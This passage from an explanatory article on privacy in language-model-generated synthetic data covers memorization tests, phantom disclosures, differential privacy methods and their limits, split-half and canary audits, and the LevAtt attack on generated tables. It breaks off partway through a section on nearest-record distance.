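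The calculation works because an unseen passage, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 5,001 scores, so its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 5,001. Statisticians call this a conformal test, and it doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. The test needs enough controls because with only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, and no candidate could pass at 0.1%, however high it scored.

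The team applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B using Wikipedia. The candidates were 5,000 passages from entries in the training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by greedy decoding. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. The second figure is about 24% of the first, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions are false positives that occur because the text is predictable. This estimate applies to the whole group and doesn't identify which matches were memorized.

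When the team asked for 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and 0.02% of the unseen control passages. The 0.02% was a single passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

### Why short fields are the hard case

An exact match is weaker evidence of memorization when the passage is short. In tests on single tokens, the model got 65% of the training passages right and 58% of the unseen ones. At three tokens, it still got about 22% of the unseen ones right. A phone number or a postcode is usually only a few tokens long, so a match could be chance.

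The threshold also depends on length. To keep false positives to 0.1% on 10-token passages, the team had to set it at a probability of 0.95, so a candidate passed only if the model was nearly certain to produce it. For 50 tokens, the threshold was 0.0000089, or about 1 in 112,000, because the model almost never assigns even that small a probability to unseen text of that length.

These thresholds are for Wikipedia prose and wouldn't carry over directly to phone numbers. The next few words of an encyclopedia entry are often easy to guess, unlike the last seven digits of a stranger's phone number. If a model assigns a probability of 0.48 to the correct number after a person's name, but only about one in ten million to numbers that were not in its training data, the evidence for memorization is strong even though the number is short. To make this comparison, a researcher needs the model's probabilities,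 the owner's name and a set of comparable numbers that were not in the training data.

A developer who asks a chatbot for 20 customers normally has none of these. The developer can only look up the numbers, and about half of them may be real by chance. Finding the right name with a number would help much more, as the table of fields suggests. A postcode is even less useful than a number, because thousands of people can share one and a model can often work it out from the city and street.

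One way around the problem is to compare how often a large set of generated records matches the system's training data with how often it matches comparable data the system wasn't trained on. Auditors use this method to count phantom disclosures in synthetic datasets.

### What the comparison can get wrong

If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, they score too low, the threshold drops, and the researcher will mistake ordinary predictable text for memorized text. With customer records, this could happen if the researcher compared a company's formulaic email addresses with unseen addresses from a service where people choose whatever they like.

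The opposite error occurs when some controls were in the training data. The Wikipedia team found that 12 of its 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, even though the entries were dated later. At the strictest setting, where a candidate had to beat every control, the estimated memorized share was 0.44% with those 12 included and 3.06% without them.

Clean controls may be especially hard to find for phone numbers because carriers reuse them. According to the FCC report, a carrier keeps a disconnected home number out of use for 45 to 90 days, and a business number for up to a year, before it can go to someone else. A number that a new subscriber got last month could have been on the web for years under the previous owner's name.

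The false-positive rate also applies to each candidate separately. If a researcher tests 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1%, about five will pass by chance. The Wikipedia team calculates that it would take about five million controls to keep the chance of even one false claim below 0.1% across 5,000 candidates. A company that checks a large synthetic dataset one record at a time should expect a few false alarms.

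A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized. The model might produce it after a different prompt, or produce a near copy that an exact comparison misses. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues looked for these near copies. Finding them by random sampling can take around 100,000 attempts per passage, so their method follows the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original.

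With this method, Cooper and colleagues could extract 2.57% of Wikipedia sequences from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% when they required an exact match. In some of their tests, the model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly but a probability above 0.85 of reproducing it nearly word for word. Near matches matter for patient notes, because a note still exposes the patient if the model changes a comma.

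### Harm without memorization

A model can also memorize a record that nobody will ever see. The team behind *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer novel by the same author as the control. By this comparison, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

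1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a passage at the threshold, where p was 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of generating it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. If a customer's record were memorized this faintly, the company would have a reason to look into its training data, but ordinary requests would pose little danger to the customer.

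A person whose number a model makes up can be in more danger than one whose number it memorized. If a developer's test system texts the 20 invented customers, about ten strangers may get a message. An invented patient note can do more harm. If its name and street happen to match a real woman's, a neighbor who reads it may believe she has the disease it describes. The model made up the diagnosis, so it disclosed nothing about her, but she may find that hard to explain.

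Because carriers reassign phone numbers, a memorized number can also harm someone who was never in the training data. For example, the model may have learned the number from a plumber's website that went offline years ago, and the number may now belong to someone else.

Finding out whether the model memorized a number helps a developer decide what to fix. If it did, the developer may need to remove data or filter the output. If the match was chance, the developer needs to change how the model makes up numbers, for example by having it use ones reserved for fiction, so that it doesn't give out a stranger's number.

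## What differential privacy guarantees for generated records

Differential privacy mathematically limits what any output could reveal about one person's data. A developer builds it in by adding randomness where the system uses the private data. The limit also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas an extraction test can find a leak but can't rule one out, because the next prompt might succeed where the last one failed.

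Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patient notes, one per patient, and wants to publish synthetic ones. Call the full set D, and let D′ be the same set without the note of one patient, Maria. If the hospital's method would produce much the same output from either set, the output can't reveal much about her note. Formally, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

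M is the method, which must involve chance. S is any collection of outputs, such as all the synthetic datasets that contain Maria's phone number, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the method's output falls in that collection. The constant e is about 2.718. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives a stronger guarantee. At an epsilon of 1, an output can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with Maria's note as without it, and at 10 it can be about 22,000 times as likely. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the same limit applies to how much less likely her note can make an output.

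Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. It needs to be tiny because a method that published each note word for word with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even at an epsilon of zero. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide mostly by Google researchers, suggests keeping delta below 1/n, where n is the number of people, for example at 1/n^1.1. For the hospital, that is about 1 in 150,000.

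### What a snooper could learn

Imagine a snooper who thinks there is a 1% chance that Maria's note was in the hospital's data. If we ignore delta, seeing the synthetic notes can multiply the snooper's odds by at most e^ε. Amin and colleagues use this limit in their audits. If p is the snooper's starting belief, the highest belief the output can justify is

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^−ε)

| Epsilon | Highest justified belief, starting from 1% |
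|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and they hold even if the snooper already has every other patient's note. A real snooper with less information may learn almost nothing at any of these values.

The hospital's guarantee also depends on what it counts as one record. If its method protects individual notes and Maria has five, the limit applies once for each note, so her epsilon is 5 when the hospital reports 1. The snooper's confidence could then rise from 1% to 60%. The same arithmetic applies to an address that five family members share, if it appears in a note for each of them. In general, epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records that contain the information, and the snooper's possible odds grow exponentially with epsilon.

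This is a serious weakness because models are most likely to memorize information that appears many times. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a bank's chat assistant, where a customer's account number may appear in many conversations. They recommend treating everything one person contributed as a single record, which they call user-level protection. This works well when each record belongs to one person, but it is harder with email, where Maria's address may also appear in messages that other people wrote. If the company counts each email as its sender's data, Maria's protection doesn't cover those copies.

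### Training with clipped and noisy updates

The most common way to generate text under the guarantee is to fine-tune a public model on the private records with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary fine-tuning, the software computes a gradient for each record, a list of the changes to the weights that would make that record more probable. It then averages the gradients of a batch of records and adjusts the weights accordingly. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so change the model a lot.

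DP-SGD caps each record's gradient and then adds random noise to the total:

clipped gradient = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / B

Here g is one record's gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, C is the cap, B is the number of records in the batch and η is the step size. With a cap of 1, the software divides a gradient of length 4 by 4 and leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged. It draws the noise from a bell curve whose width is proportional to C. Since no record can move the sum by more than C, the noise hides whether Maria's note was in the batch. Patterns that thousands of notes share, such as how a doctor lists medications, add up and remain detectable despite the noise. A separate calculation, privacy accounting, tracks how much epsilon the training run has used.

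The hospital can then generate 20 notes or 20 million without raising epsilon. Sampling uses the trained weights and fresh random numbers, and never goes back to the patients' notes. If w stands for any set of weights that training might produce, and T for any set of generated datasets, then

Pr[output in T] = Σ over w of Pr[training produces w] × Pr[w generates an output in T]

Removing Maria's note changes only the first factor, and by no more than the guarantee allows. The second factor stays the same, so the sum obeys the same limit. This property is called post-processing. It would no longer apply if the hospital compared the generated notes with the real ones and threw some out, because that would use the private data again. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the privacy budget for such a step, for example an epsilon of 9 for training and 1 for selection.

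### Leaving the model's weights alone

Private prediction applies the privacy protection to the model's answers and leaves its weights unchanged. The software splits the private records among many prompts, each asking for a text similar to the records it contains. It combines the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds randomness, picks one token and appends it to every prompt. Maria's note appears in only one prompt, so it has little influence on which token is picked.

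When a model generates records from private prompts, each new token uses the private data again and adds to epsilon. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, about 1,000 private records yield about 25 synthetic ones of 200 tokens each at an epsilon of 10. Some newer methods add less to epsilon by running a public model first and using the private prompts only when the two predictions differ. In a patient note, the phrase "the patient reports" could then add almost nothing to epsilon.

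Private evolution uses private data only to choose among samples that a public model writes. The model first writes a pool of samples from a general description, such as "discharge notes for heart patients". The hospital then converts every sample and every private note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each private note counts as one vote for the sample closest to it. The hospital adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the samples with the most votes, and asks the public model to rewrite them for the next round. Each patient has one vote per round, so a small amount of noise is enough to hide that vote.

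Private evolution doesn't put any private text into the model, so the model can't copy a sentence from Maria's note. The method also works through a commercial model's ordinary interface. But the public model must be able to write the kind of text the hospital needs, and someone has to write a good initial description without looking at the notes. Ponomareva and colleagues doubt, for example, that the method would produce coherent legal text if the public model had never seen any.

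| | Fine-tuning with DP-SGD | Private prediction | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights | Next-token probabilities | Ordinary text output |
| Private records needed | Over 10,000 | Over 5,000 | Can work with under 1,000 |
| Synthetic records | Unlimited | Few and short | Usually no more than the number of private records |
| Suits an epsilon of | About 10 | About 10, for quick prototypes | Below 1 |

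### What it costs in quality and computing

Fine-tuning with DP-SGD usually gives the best text, but it takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. The software must calculate and cap a separate gradient for every record, and it needs far larger batches to keep the added noise from overwhelming the gradients. Developers also have to search again for good training settings. Ponomareva and colleagues say that an epsilon of 1 or less is not currently practical for fine-tuning large language models. In most existing work, the generated texts are at most a few hundred tokens long and tend to be shorter than the real ones, which is a problem for anyone who wants a full medical history.

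Performance suffers more when a model is trained with the guarantee from the beginning. Cyffers (2025) notes in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that a fully private image classifier reaches 39.2% accuracy on a standard test at an epsilon of 8, compared with about 90% for the best ordinary one. A language model has been trained with an epsilon of 2, but Cyffers estimates that such models are about five years behind ordinary ones.

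*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports a steep drop in accuracy even for fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned two small, old models, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, on about 9,000 Reddit posts from people in financial hardship. They then trained another model on the synthetic posts and measured how often it predicted the next word correctly. Without noise, the accuracies were 17.9% and 24.4%. With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 4, 2 or 1, they were about 5%. This is probably close to a worst case, because the dataset was smaller than Ponomareva and colleagues recommend for DP-SGD, and poor training settings can make the method look worse than it is.

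Mistakes in the software can also make the reported epsilon wrong. The standard accounting assumes that each record has an independent random chance of being in each batch. Most training software instead shuffles the records and splits them into fixed-size batches, which is easier to run efficiently. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work showing that the true epsilon can then be up to four times the reported one.

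### A guarantee that covers only one step

*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* introduces RPSG, a method it describes as having a formal differential privacy mechanism. RPSG first picks private posts at random and masks details such as phone numbers. For each post, a summarizing model writes five shorter versions. The software scores each version by its similarity to the original, adds noise to the scores, and keeps the version with the highest noisy score. A language model then rewrites this version twice. Finally, the software removes outputs that are too similar to the private posts or look memorized, and masks personal details again.

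The paper's formal proof covers only the noisy choice among the five versions, and only for an epsilon of up to 1. But all five summarize the same private post. Suppose a man's post says he lost his job at a shipyard the week his daughter was diagnosed with leukemia. Every version may mention both facts, so it hardly matters which one the noise selects. If his post were not in the data, none of the five would exist, and an output with this story would be very unlikely. The small epsilon in the proof doesn't limit how much his post raises that likelihood. The filter at the end also uses the private posts, without any noise.

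The published dataset as a whole has no differential privacy guarantee. Most of the main results set epsilon to infinity, which means they use no noise. The method may still protect people in practice, because summarizing and rewriting remove details, but the evidence for that is how well the output resisted particular attacks. The researchers say they did not test whether someone could piece together a person's profile from many synthetic posts.

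A hospital choosing among such tools should ask which steps use the private data and whether the guarantee covers all of them. In private evolution, the notes affect the output only through the noisy votes, so the guarantee covers everything the hospital releases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a guarantee that covers every step applies only to the dataset the developer chose to protect. If the hospital fine-tunes a public model, the guarantee doesn't protect the web pages in the model's pretraining data, even where they contain some of the same details as the notes. Cyffers argues that developers should count such overlaps when they report epsilon, since otherwise the number makes the system look more private than it is. This is hard if the public model's developer doesn't publish its training data.

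A guarantee about training also doesn't cover records in a prompt. If a nurse pastes three real notes into a chat with a model trained with differential privacy and asks for similar ones, the model can copy them word for word. Private prediction does protect records in prompts, but it hides each record's influence among many others, so three notes in one prompt are too few.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent chance matches either, since a phantom disclosure is just as likely without Maria's data as with it. A program that generated random phone numbers and never saw private data would have an epsilon of zero, yet many of its numbers could be real. Private training can even make phantom disclosures more common, because the guarantee allows a model to learn patterns such as a shop's most common area code.

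Finally, the guarantee doesn't protect facts about a group. Suppose the synthetic notes correctly show that most workers at a factory have damaged lungs. An insurer could use this against a worker who has never been to the hospital. The guarantee still holds, because the notes would have shown the same thing without any one patient. Protecting each person's data also does little to protect a secret that many people mention, such as a confidential memo that hundreds of employees paste into a chatbot whose operator trains on their conversations.

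For these reasons, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend removing personal details before private training, ideally by replacing real names and addresses with random ones. They add that removal isn't enough without differential privacy, because detection software misses some of these details.

### Whether a large epsilon means anything

Researchers agree that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection. Much of the synthetic text in papers and products has an epsilon closer to 10, and researchers disagree about how much protection that provides.

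Critics say the guarantee is worth very little when epsilon is large. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) illustrates this with randomized response, a survey technique in which people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully only some of the time. At an epsilon of 8, people could tell the truth 99.97% of the time. The paper also notes that Cynthia Dwork, who introduced differential privacy, recommended an epsilon of at most 1. *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing epsilon by economic reasoning, points out that at an epsilon of 20 the definition doesn't limit an output's probability unless that probability would be below about 2 in a billion without the person's data.

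In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025), Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that differential privacy ruins the data when epsilon is small and guarantees nothing meaningful when it is large. Developers still have to test the output for leaks, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez prefer a version of k-anonymity in which nobody can link a record to the right person with a probability above 1/k. According to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), the developers of differential privacy have also warned that a large epsilon can allow "a form of privacy theatre".

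Cyffers replies that privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method, and that blaming epsilon pushes organizations towards worse methods. Combining two k-anonymous releases of the same data, for example, can identify someone. Cyffers also gives a version of the survey example with more possible answers. People report their favorite emoji out of 3,790, and the software passes on the true answer 75% of the time and a random other one the rest of the time. Epsilon is about 9.3, but there is still real doubt about anyone's answer.

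How much doubt remains about someone's data depends on what the attacker already knows. If an attacker has narrowed someone's favorite emoji down to two, and the software reports one of them, the odds in favor of that one are over 11,000 to 1. Most real attackers know much less than the definition of differential privacy assumes. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyzes attackers who are unsure what else is in the dataset, and derives a stricter limit on their success than epsilon alone provides.

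The reported epsilon can also be larger than it needs to be. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) notes that better mathematical analysis can reduce a method's epsilon by orders of magnitude without changing the method. For example, the US Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61, a value that seems to offer no protection, for the 2020 population counts used to draw voting districts. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) traces much of that figure to converting the Bureau's original guarantee into a single epsilon with a very small delta.

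Terada and colleagues consider a snooper who tries to tell which of two versions of a person's record the census used, and who accepts a certain rate of false alarms. The original guarantee is as strict as an epsilon of about 4.25 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5%, and 3.18 at 10%. These figures are much better than 19.61, but by the standard formula the snooper could still detect up to about 70% of real cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 95% at 5%.

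For a synthetic phone number, the guarantee depends partly on how many records the developer releases. Suppose a model generates random numbers in Maria's area code, which has 7.92 million possible numbers. Without her data, a set of 20 generated numbers would include hers about once in 400,000 tries. At an epsilon of 10, her data could raise that chance to at most about 6%, a weak but real limit. With 1,000 generated numbers at the same epsilon, there are more chances to include hers, and the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. At an epsilon of 1, the chance for 1,000 numbers would be at most about 1 in 2,900.

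An epsilon of 10 isn't enough to call a large synthetic dataset safe, as critics say. But clipping and noise limit what the model can learn from one person, and the worst case is rare in practice. When Amin and colleagues audited data from differentially private methods, most of the matches with real records were phantoms. Ponomareva and colleagues accept values up to 10 but strongly encourage also testing the output. Above 10, they call the guarantee on its own "vacuous". Testing is also necessary because two training runs with the same epsilon but different settings can leak different amounts.

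### What this offers a general chatbot

When a developer asks a general chatbot for 20 sample customers, differential privacy offers almost no protection to the people in the chatbot's training data. None of the three methods covers the public model's pretraining. A developer could in principle train a whole chatbot privately, but Cyffers estimates that it would be years behind its competitors. It is also unclear what would count as one person's data on the web, where Maria's phone number might appear on her own page, in a club's newsletter and in a copied directory. If the guarantee protected each page separately, her protection would weaken with every copy.

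Differential privacy is more useful for protecting the developer's own customers. If the developer names only the fields and formats, and the model has never seen the customer database, the output does not depend on which customers are in it. Epsilon with respect to that database is therefore zero, which is lower than any method that uses the records can achieve, and the developer gets this guarantee without extra work. The guarantee no longer holds once the chatbot can read any of the database, whether through a connected file or a few pasted rows.

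Someone who needs the statistical patterns in private records, like the researcher working with the hospital, can't get them from a schema-only request. Asking a chatbot to rewrite the notes with changed details gives no formal privacy guarantee. The chatbot can instead suggest private evolution, or DP-SGD if there are enough records. For private evolution, it can also write the first pool of samples without seeing any patient's notes.

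## Tests of datasets generated from private records

A hospital can test synthetic patient notes before publishing them. Unlike someone testing a chatbot, it knows exactly which records its system used. If it withholds some patients' records from the system, it can also measure how often the synthetic notes match those patients.

### Splitting the records in half

In an audit designed by Amin and colleagues, the hospital flips a coin for each patient to decide whether the record goes into a source half, which the generator uses, or a held-out half, which it doesn't. After generating the notes, the hospital lists every detail that only one person in the two halves has, such as a phone number or an unusual phrase. It then searches the synthetic notes for these details and counts the matches from each half.

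A match with a held-out patient is a phantom disclosure, because the generator never used that patient's record. Patients were assigned to the two halves by coin flip, so phantom disclosures should be about equally common in both. If the source half has many more matches, the generator has probably disclosed real data. The hospital needs only the records and the synthetic notes to run this audit, so the audit works for any method of generating text.

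In one test, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on half of a dataset called Finance, which contains fictitious names, phone numbers and bank details. The model then generated 100,000 documents. Detection software found 763 matches with personal details that only one person in the dataset had, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half. The excess is

492 − 271 = 221

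so training on these records probably caused about 221 of the matches.

Of the 492 matches from the training half, 271 would probably have occurred without training, since the held-out half also had 271. On that reasoning, about 542 of the 763 total matches, or 71%, were phantoms. Amin and colleagues put the figure at over 35% because they count only the held-out matches. Without a held-out half, an auditor would have attributed all 492 matches to training, more than twice the best estimate of 221. The subtraction works only for the group, so nobody can tell which of the 492 matched details came from training.

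To check that luck can't explain the excess, the team calculates the lowest share of training-half matches that fits the result. If m is the number of matches, T is the number from the training half, and dᵢ is the number that belong to person i, then with 95% confidence the share is at least

T/m − √(1.5 × Σ dᵢ²) / m

For Finance, T/m is 64.5%, and its lower limit of 59.0% is above the 50% expected by chance. Squaring dᵢ makes the test more cautious when a few people account for most of the matches.

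The team also fine-tuned the same model with DP-SGD (epsilon = 10), which limits each record's influence and adds noise. In Finance, this produced only 26 matches with personal details, 15 from the training half and 11 from the held-out half. If matches were equally likely to come from either half, the training half would be favored at least this strongly about 28% of the time, so there is no sign that the model disclosed anyone's data.

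With so few matches, though, the test could miss a small leak. By the formula above, at least 20 of the 26 would have had to come from the training half for the team to rule out chance. A model that wrote nonsense would also pass this audit, and the noisy model probably generated fewer realistic details of any kind, since the held-out matches also fell from 271 to 11.

### Rewriting real records

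Many organisations skip fine-tuning and ask a model to rewrite their records. Amin and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the records in the source half and told it to leave out personal information and avoid repeating exact sentences. On a dataset of job postings, the rewritten text still contained 121 unique personal details, 116 from the source half and 5 from the held-out half.

The dataset had about 33,000 such details, so Gemini reproduced roughly 0.7% of those in the source half. The rate is low, but each of the 116 matches is probably a real disclosure, since about 96% of all matches came from the records in the prompts. Results on the other datasets varied. In Panorama, a set of invented biographies, 37 matches came from the source half and 2 from the held-out half. In Finance, the counts were 17 and 14, a difference that chance could easily explain.

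The team can turn a split like this into a lower limit on epsilon, the measure of how much one person's data can affect the output. If A is the lowest plausible share from the source half, and the halves are equally large, then

epsilon ≥ ln(A / (1 − A))

For the job postings, A is 0.836, so epsilon is at least 1.6. When the team counted people instead of details, this lower bound rose to 2.3. The real value may be much higher, because ordinary rewriting doesn't limit how much text the model can copy.

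Copied passages are harder to count. The team searched for sequences of 11 to 20 words that occur in only one record. Rewritten comments from New York Times readers contained 1,358 sequences from the source half and 10 from the held-out half. But a single 30-word passage contains 155 overlapping sequences of these lengths, so a handful of copied comments could produce most of the total. The formula accounts for this, so the lower limit was only 31%, too low to rule out chance.

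A rewrite can also expose someone without repeating any of their words. One reader argued that FIFA would not void championships won by Colombian clubs backed by drug money, and a rewritten comment made the same argument about the same clubs in different words. To detect such cases, the team converted each text into an embedding and measured how close the most unusual real records in each dataset were to their nearest synthetic ones.

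Researchers usually summarize this kind of test with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from the source half looks more like the synthetic data than a randomly chosen held-out record does. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The New York Times comments scored 0.93 and a collection of tweets scored 0.86, although both datasets contained too few unique personal details for the software to find any matches. A publisher who searched only for names and phone numbers would have found no leak in either dataset.

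### Planting records to see if they resurface

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the data. It can do harm even if the record's contents stay secret. For example, learning that someone is in a dataset of HIV patients reveals their diagnosis.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, tested membership with canaries, artificial records that researchers plant in training data. They wrote 1,000 canaries and gave each a 50% chance of inclusion. Each included canary appeared several times, 12 in the basic setup. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on film reviews or news articles with the canaries mixed in, and had it generate a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

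The attacker in this experiment sees only the synthetic text and trains a very simple model on it, which predicts each word from the one before:

P(next word | word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the word + V)

V is the size of the vocabulary. If a canary was in the training data, its word pairs should be slightly more common in the synthetic text, so this model should give the canary a higher probability. Some canaries consist of common pairs and would score well anyway. The team therefore divided each canary's score by its average score from four comparison models, two of which had trained on it.

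The main AUC scores for detecting canaries from the synthetic text were 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. An attacker who could see the fine-tuned model's probabilities scored above 0.9 in every setup. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model.

In one setup, an average of 29.6 of a canary's 49 word pairs appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 when it wasn't, a difference no reader would notice. Sequences of eight words from the canary almost never appeared in either case. Synthetic text can therefore reveal whether a record was in the training data without revealing the record's contents.

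Canaries made of random-looking text were poor tests. The model memorized them very well but rarely used any of that text when asked for an ordinary film review, and the AUC fell towards 0.5. For reviews, the best canaries began with 30 ordinary words and ended with 20 unusual ones. An auditor who plants random strings in a hospital's notes could conclude that the synthetic notes are safe when a more ordinary record would have been detectable in them.

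Amin and colleagues ran the canary method alongside their own. On text from ordinary fine-tuned models, their search for word sequences scored 0.63 on Finance, against 0.48 for the canaries. On Panorama+, an extended version of Panorama, the canaries scored 0.56 and the search scored 0.48. The canaries also scored 0.56 on the DP-SGD version of Panorama+, a signal weak enough for an epsilon of 10 to allow, although the search for unique details had found no matches there.

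The canary method took about five times as much computing, mainly because of the comparison models. It also measures what happens to records the testers invented. The split-half audit is more informative for a hospital deciding whether to publish, because it counts the patients' own details. Canaries are more useful when the hospital wants to know how bad a leak could be for a record that occurs many times.

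### Comparing defenses on medical records

*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, from October 2026, compares several defenses on the same data. The researchers generated 5,000 fictitious patient records with a program called Synthea, then added 100 canaries, each listing a nonexistent drug, such as Mabsartinib, for an invented patient. Each canary appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, with 20 canaries at each frequency.

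The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, on this data with each defense in place. It measured how much probability each model gave the made-up drug after the rest of the patient's record, and after a plain question about what the patient took. It measured usefulness by how well the models predicted unseen records.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Trains on the records as they are | Most useful, heavy leakage |
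| Removing identifiers | Replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders | Little protection |
| Goldfish | Skips about a quarter of the tokens when calculating what to learn | Useful, poor protection |
| DP-SGD, epsilon of 8 | Limits each record's influence and adds noise | Strong protection, less useful than most |
| Rewriting | Paraphrases each record, keeping the medical facts | In between |
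| Privacy-aware rewriting | Also replaces rare details with plausible fictional ones | Best balance |

Removing identifiers was bound to do badly here, because a drug name isn't an identifier and the software left it in. The failure is still realistic, since a rare treatment can identify a patient as surely as a surname. GPT-5.5 also protected the canaries better than smaller or older models did when used for the rewriting.

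Privacy-aware rewriting can introduce errors that these measures can miss. In the paper's example, the rewriting model replaced Mabsartinib with imatinib, a real cancer drug, in the record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay. A model that trains on the new record can still learn what medical records look like, but a researcher studying which drugs patients with high blood pressure take would get a wrong answer.

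The comparison measures leakage from a model trained on the rewritten records, but a hospital that publishes the records themselves faces a different risk. A phone number that survives rewriting once may be too rare for the next model to memorize, yet anyone who downloads the dataset can read it. Details can survive even when a model is instructed to remove them, as 116 did in the job postings. The two studies also gave different instructions. Gemini was told to omit personal information, whereas the privacy-aware prompt covered anything rare enough to identify the patient.

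The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the rewritten records for privacy and quality without any fine-tuning. Its privacy grades closely tracked the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but its quality grades were negatively correlated (−0.64) with the models' actual performance. A hospital could use such a grader to compare rewriting methods on privacy, but not to choose the most useful dataset.

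### Digits that models copy into tables

A language model writes a table row as text, one token at a time, so it can copy part of a number and get the rest wrong. *When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called LevAtt to detect such partial copying. LevAtt treats each row as a string of characters and measures the edit distance between rows, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The attacker takes a row that might have been in the source data and finds the synthetic row closest to it. The smaller the distance, the more likely the row was in the source data.

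Suppose a real customer has a balance of 48,213 and a synthetic one has 98,213. The balances are 50,000 apart, so the two customers look very different in an ordinary numerical comparison. But only the first digit differs, so the edit distance is 1, which suggests that the model copied the last four digits.

Ward and colleagues first tested models that had example rows in the prompt, as when someone pastes part of a spreadsheet into a chat and asks for similar rows. They used 35 public datasets, gave each model 32, 64 or 128 rows, and asked for the same number of new ones. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 315 runs per model. The table shows each model's average over all its runs and over the 20 in which it leaked most.

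| Model | AUC, all runs | AUC, worst 20 runs | Rows detected with no false alarms, worst 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

Llama is a general language model that anyone can download, and TabPFN-v2 is a smaller model built for tables. The worst leak came from TabPFN-v2 when its prompt held 128 rows from MoneyBall, a set of baseball statistics. LevAtt scored a perfect 1.0 there, separating every row in the prompt from every row that wasn't. Attacks that compared the numbers by size did not detect the leak.

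Ward and colleagues conclude that larger models leak more, but this comparison is weak support because the three models differ in much more than size. The gap between the average and the worst runs is more useful to a data owner. A model can be nearly safe on most tables and copy almost everything from one, so a good result on a public benchmark is little assurance that the model won't copy a company's own customer file.

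The team also fine-tuned models on five tables. RealTabFormer, a generator based on GPT-2, had the highest average AUC, 0.65, even though its designers had trained it to keep its output at a distance from the real rows. Most other language models scored between 0.50 and 0.60. CTGAN and TVAE, two older generators that produce a whole row at once, scored at chance.

To stop the copying, the researchers first tried changing digits at random after generation. For a value x in a column whose largest value is M, each digit changes with probability

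p_min + (p_max − p_min) × |x| / M

so large values change more. This made the attack less accurate but damaged the data. In one test, the values clustered tightly around 300, and a single change to the first digit could turn 300 into 900.

A second defense works as the model chooses each token. The software rescales the model's scores to between 0 and 1 and takes a root of each. With a tenth root, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.63 while a score of 1 stays at 1, so the model picks less likely digits more often. This lowered the AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55, with almost no change in how closely the synthetic data resembled the real data. But the researchers adjusted the setting until this particular attack failed, and they did not test an attacker who knows about the defense.

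### Why distance to the nearest record misses leaks

Companies that sell synthetic data often test it by measuring the distance to the closest record. For a synthetic record s and a real dataset D, this is

DCR(s) = the smallest distance between s and any record in D

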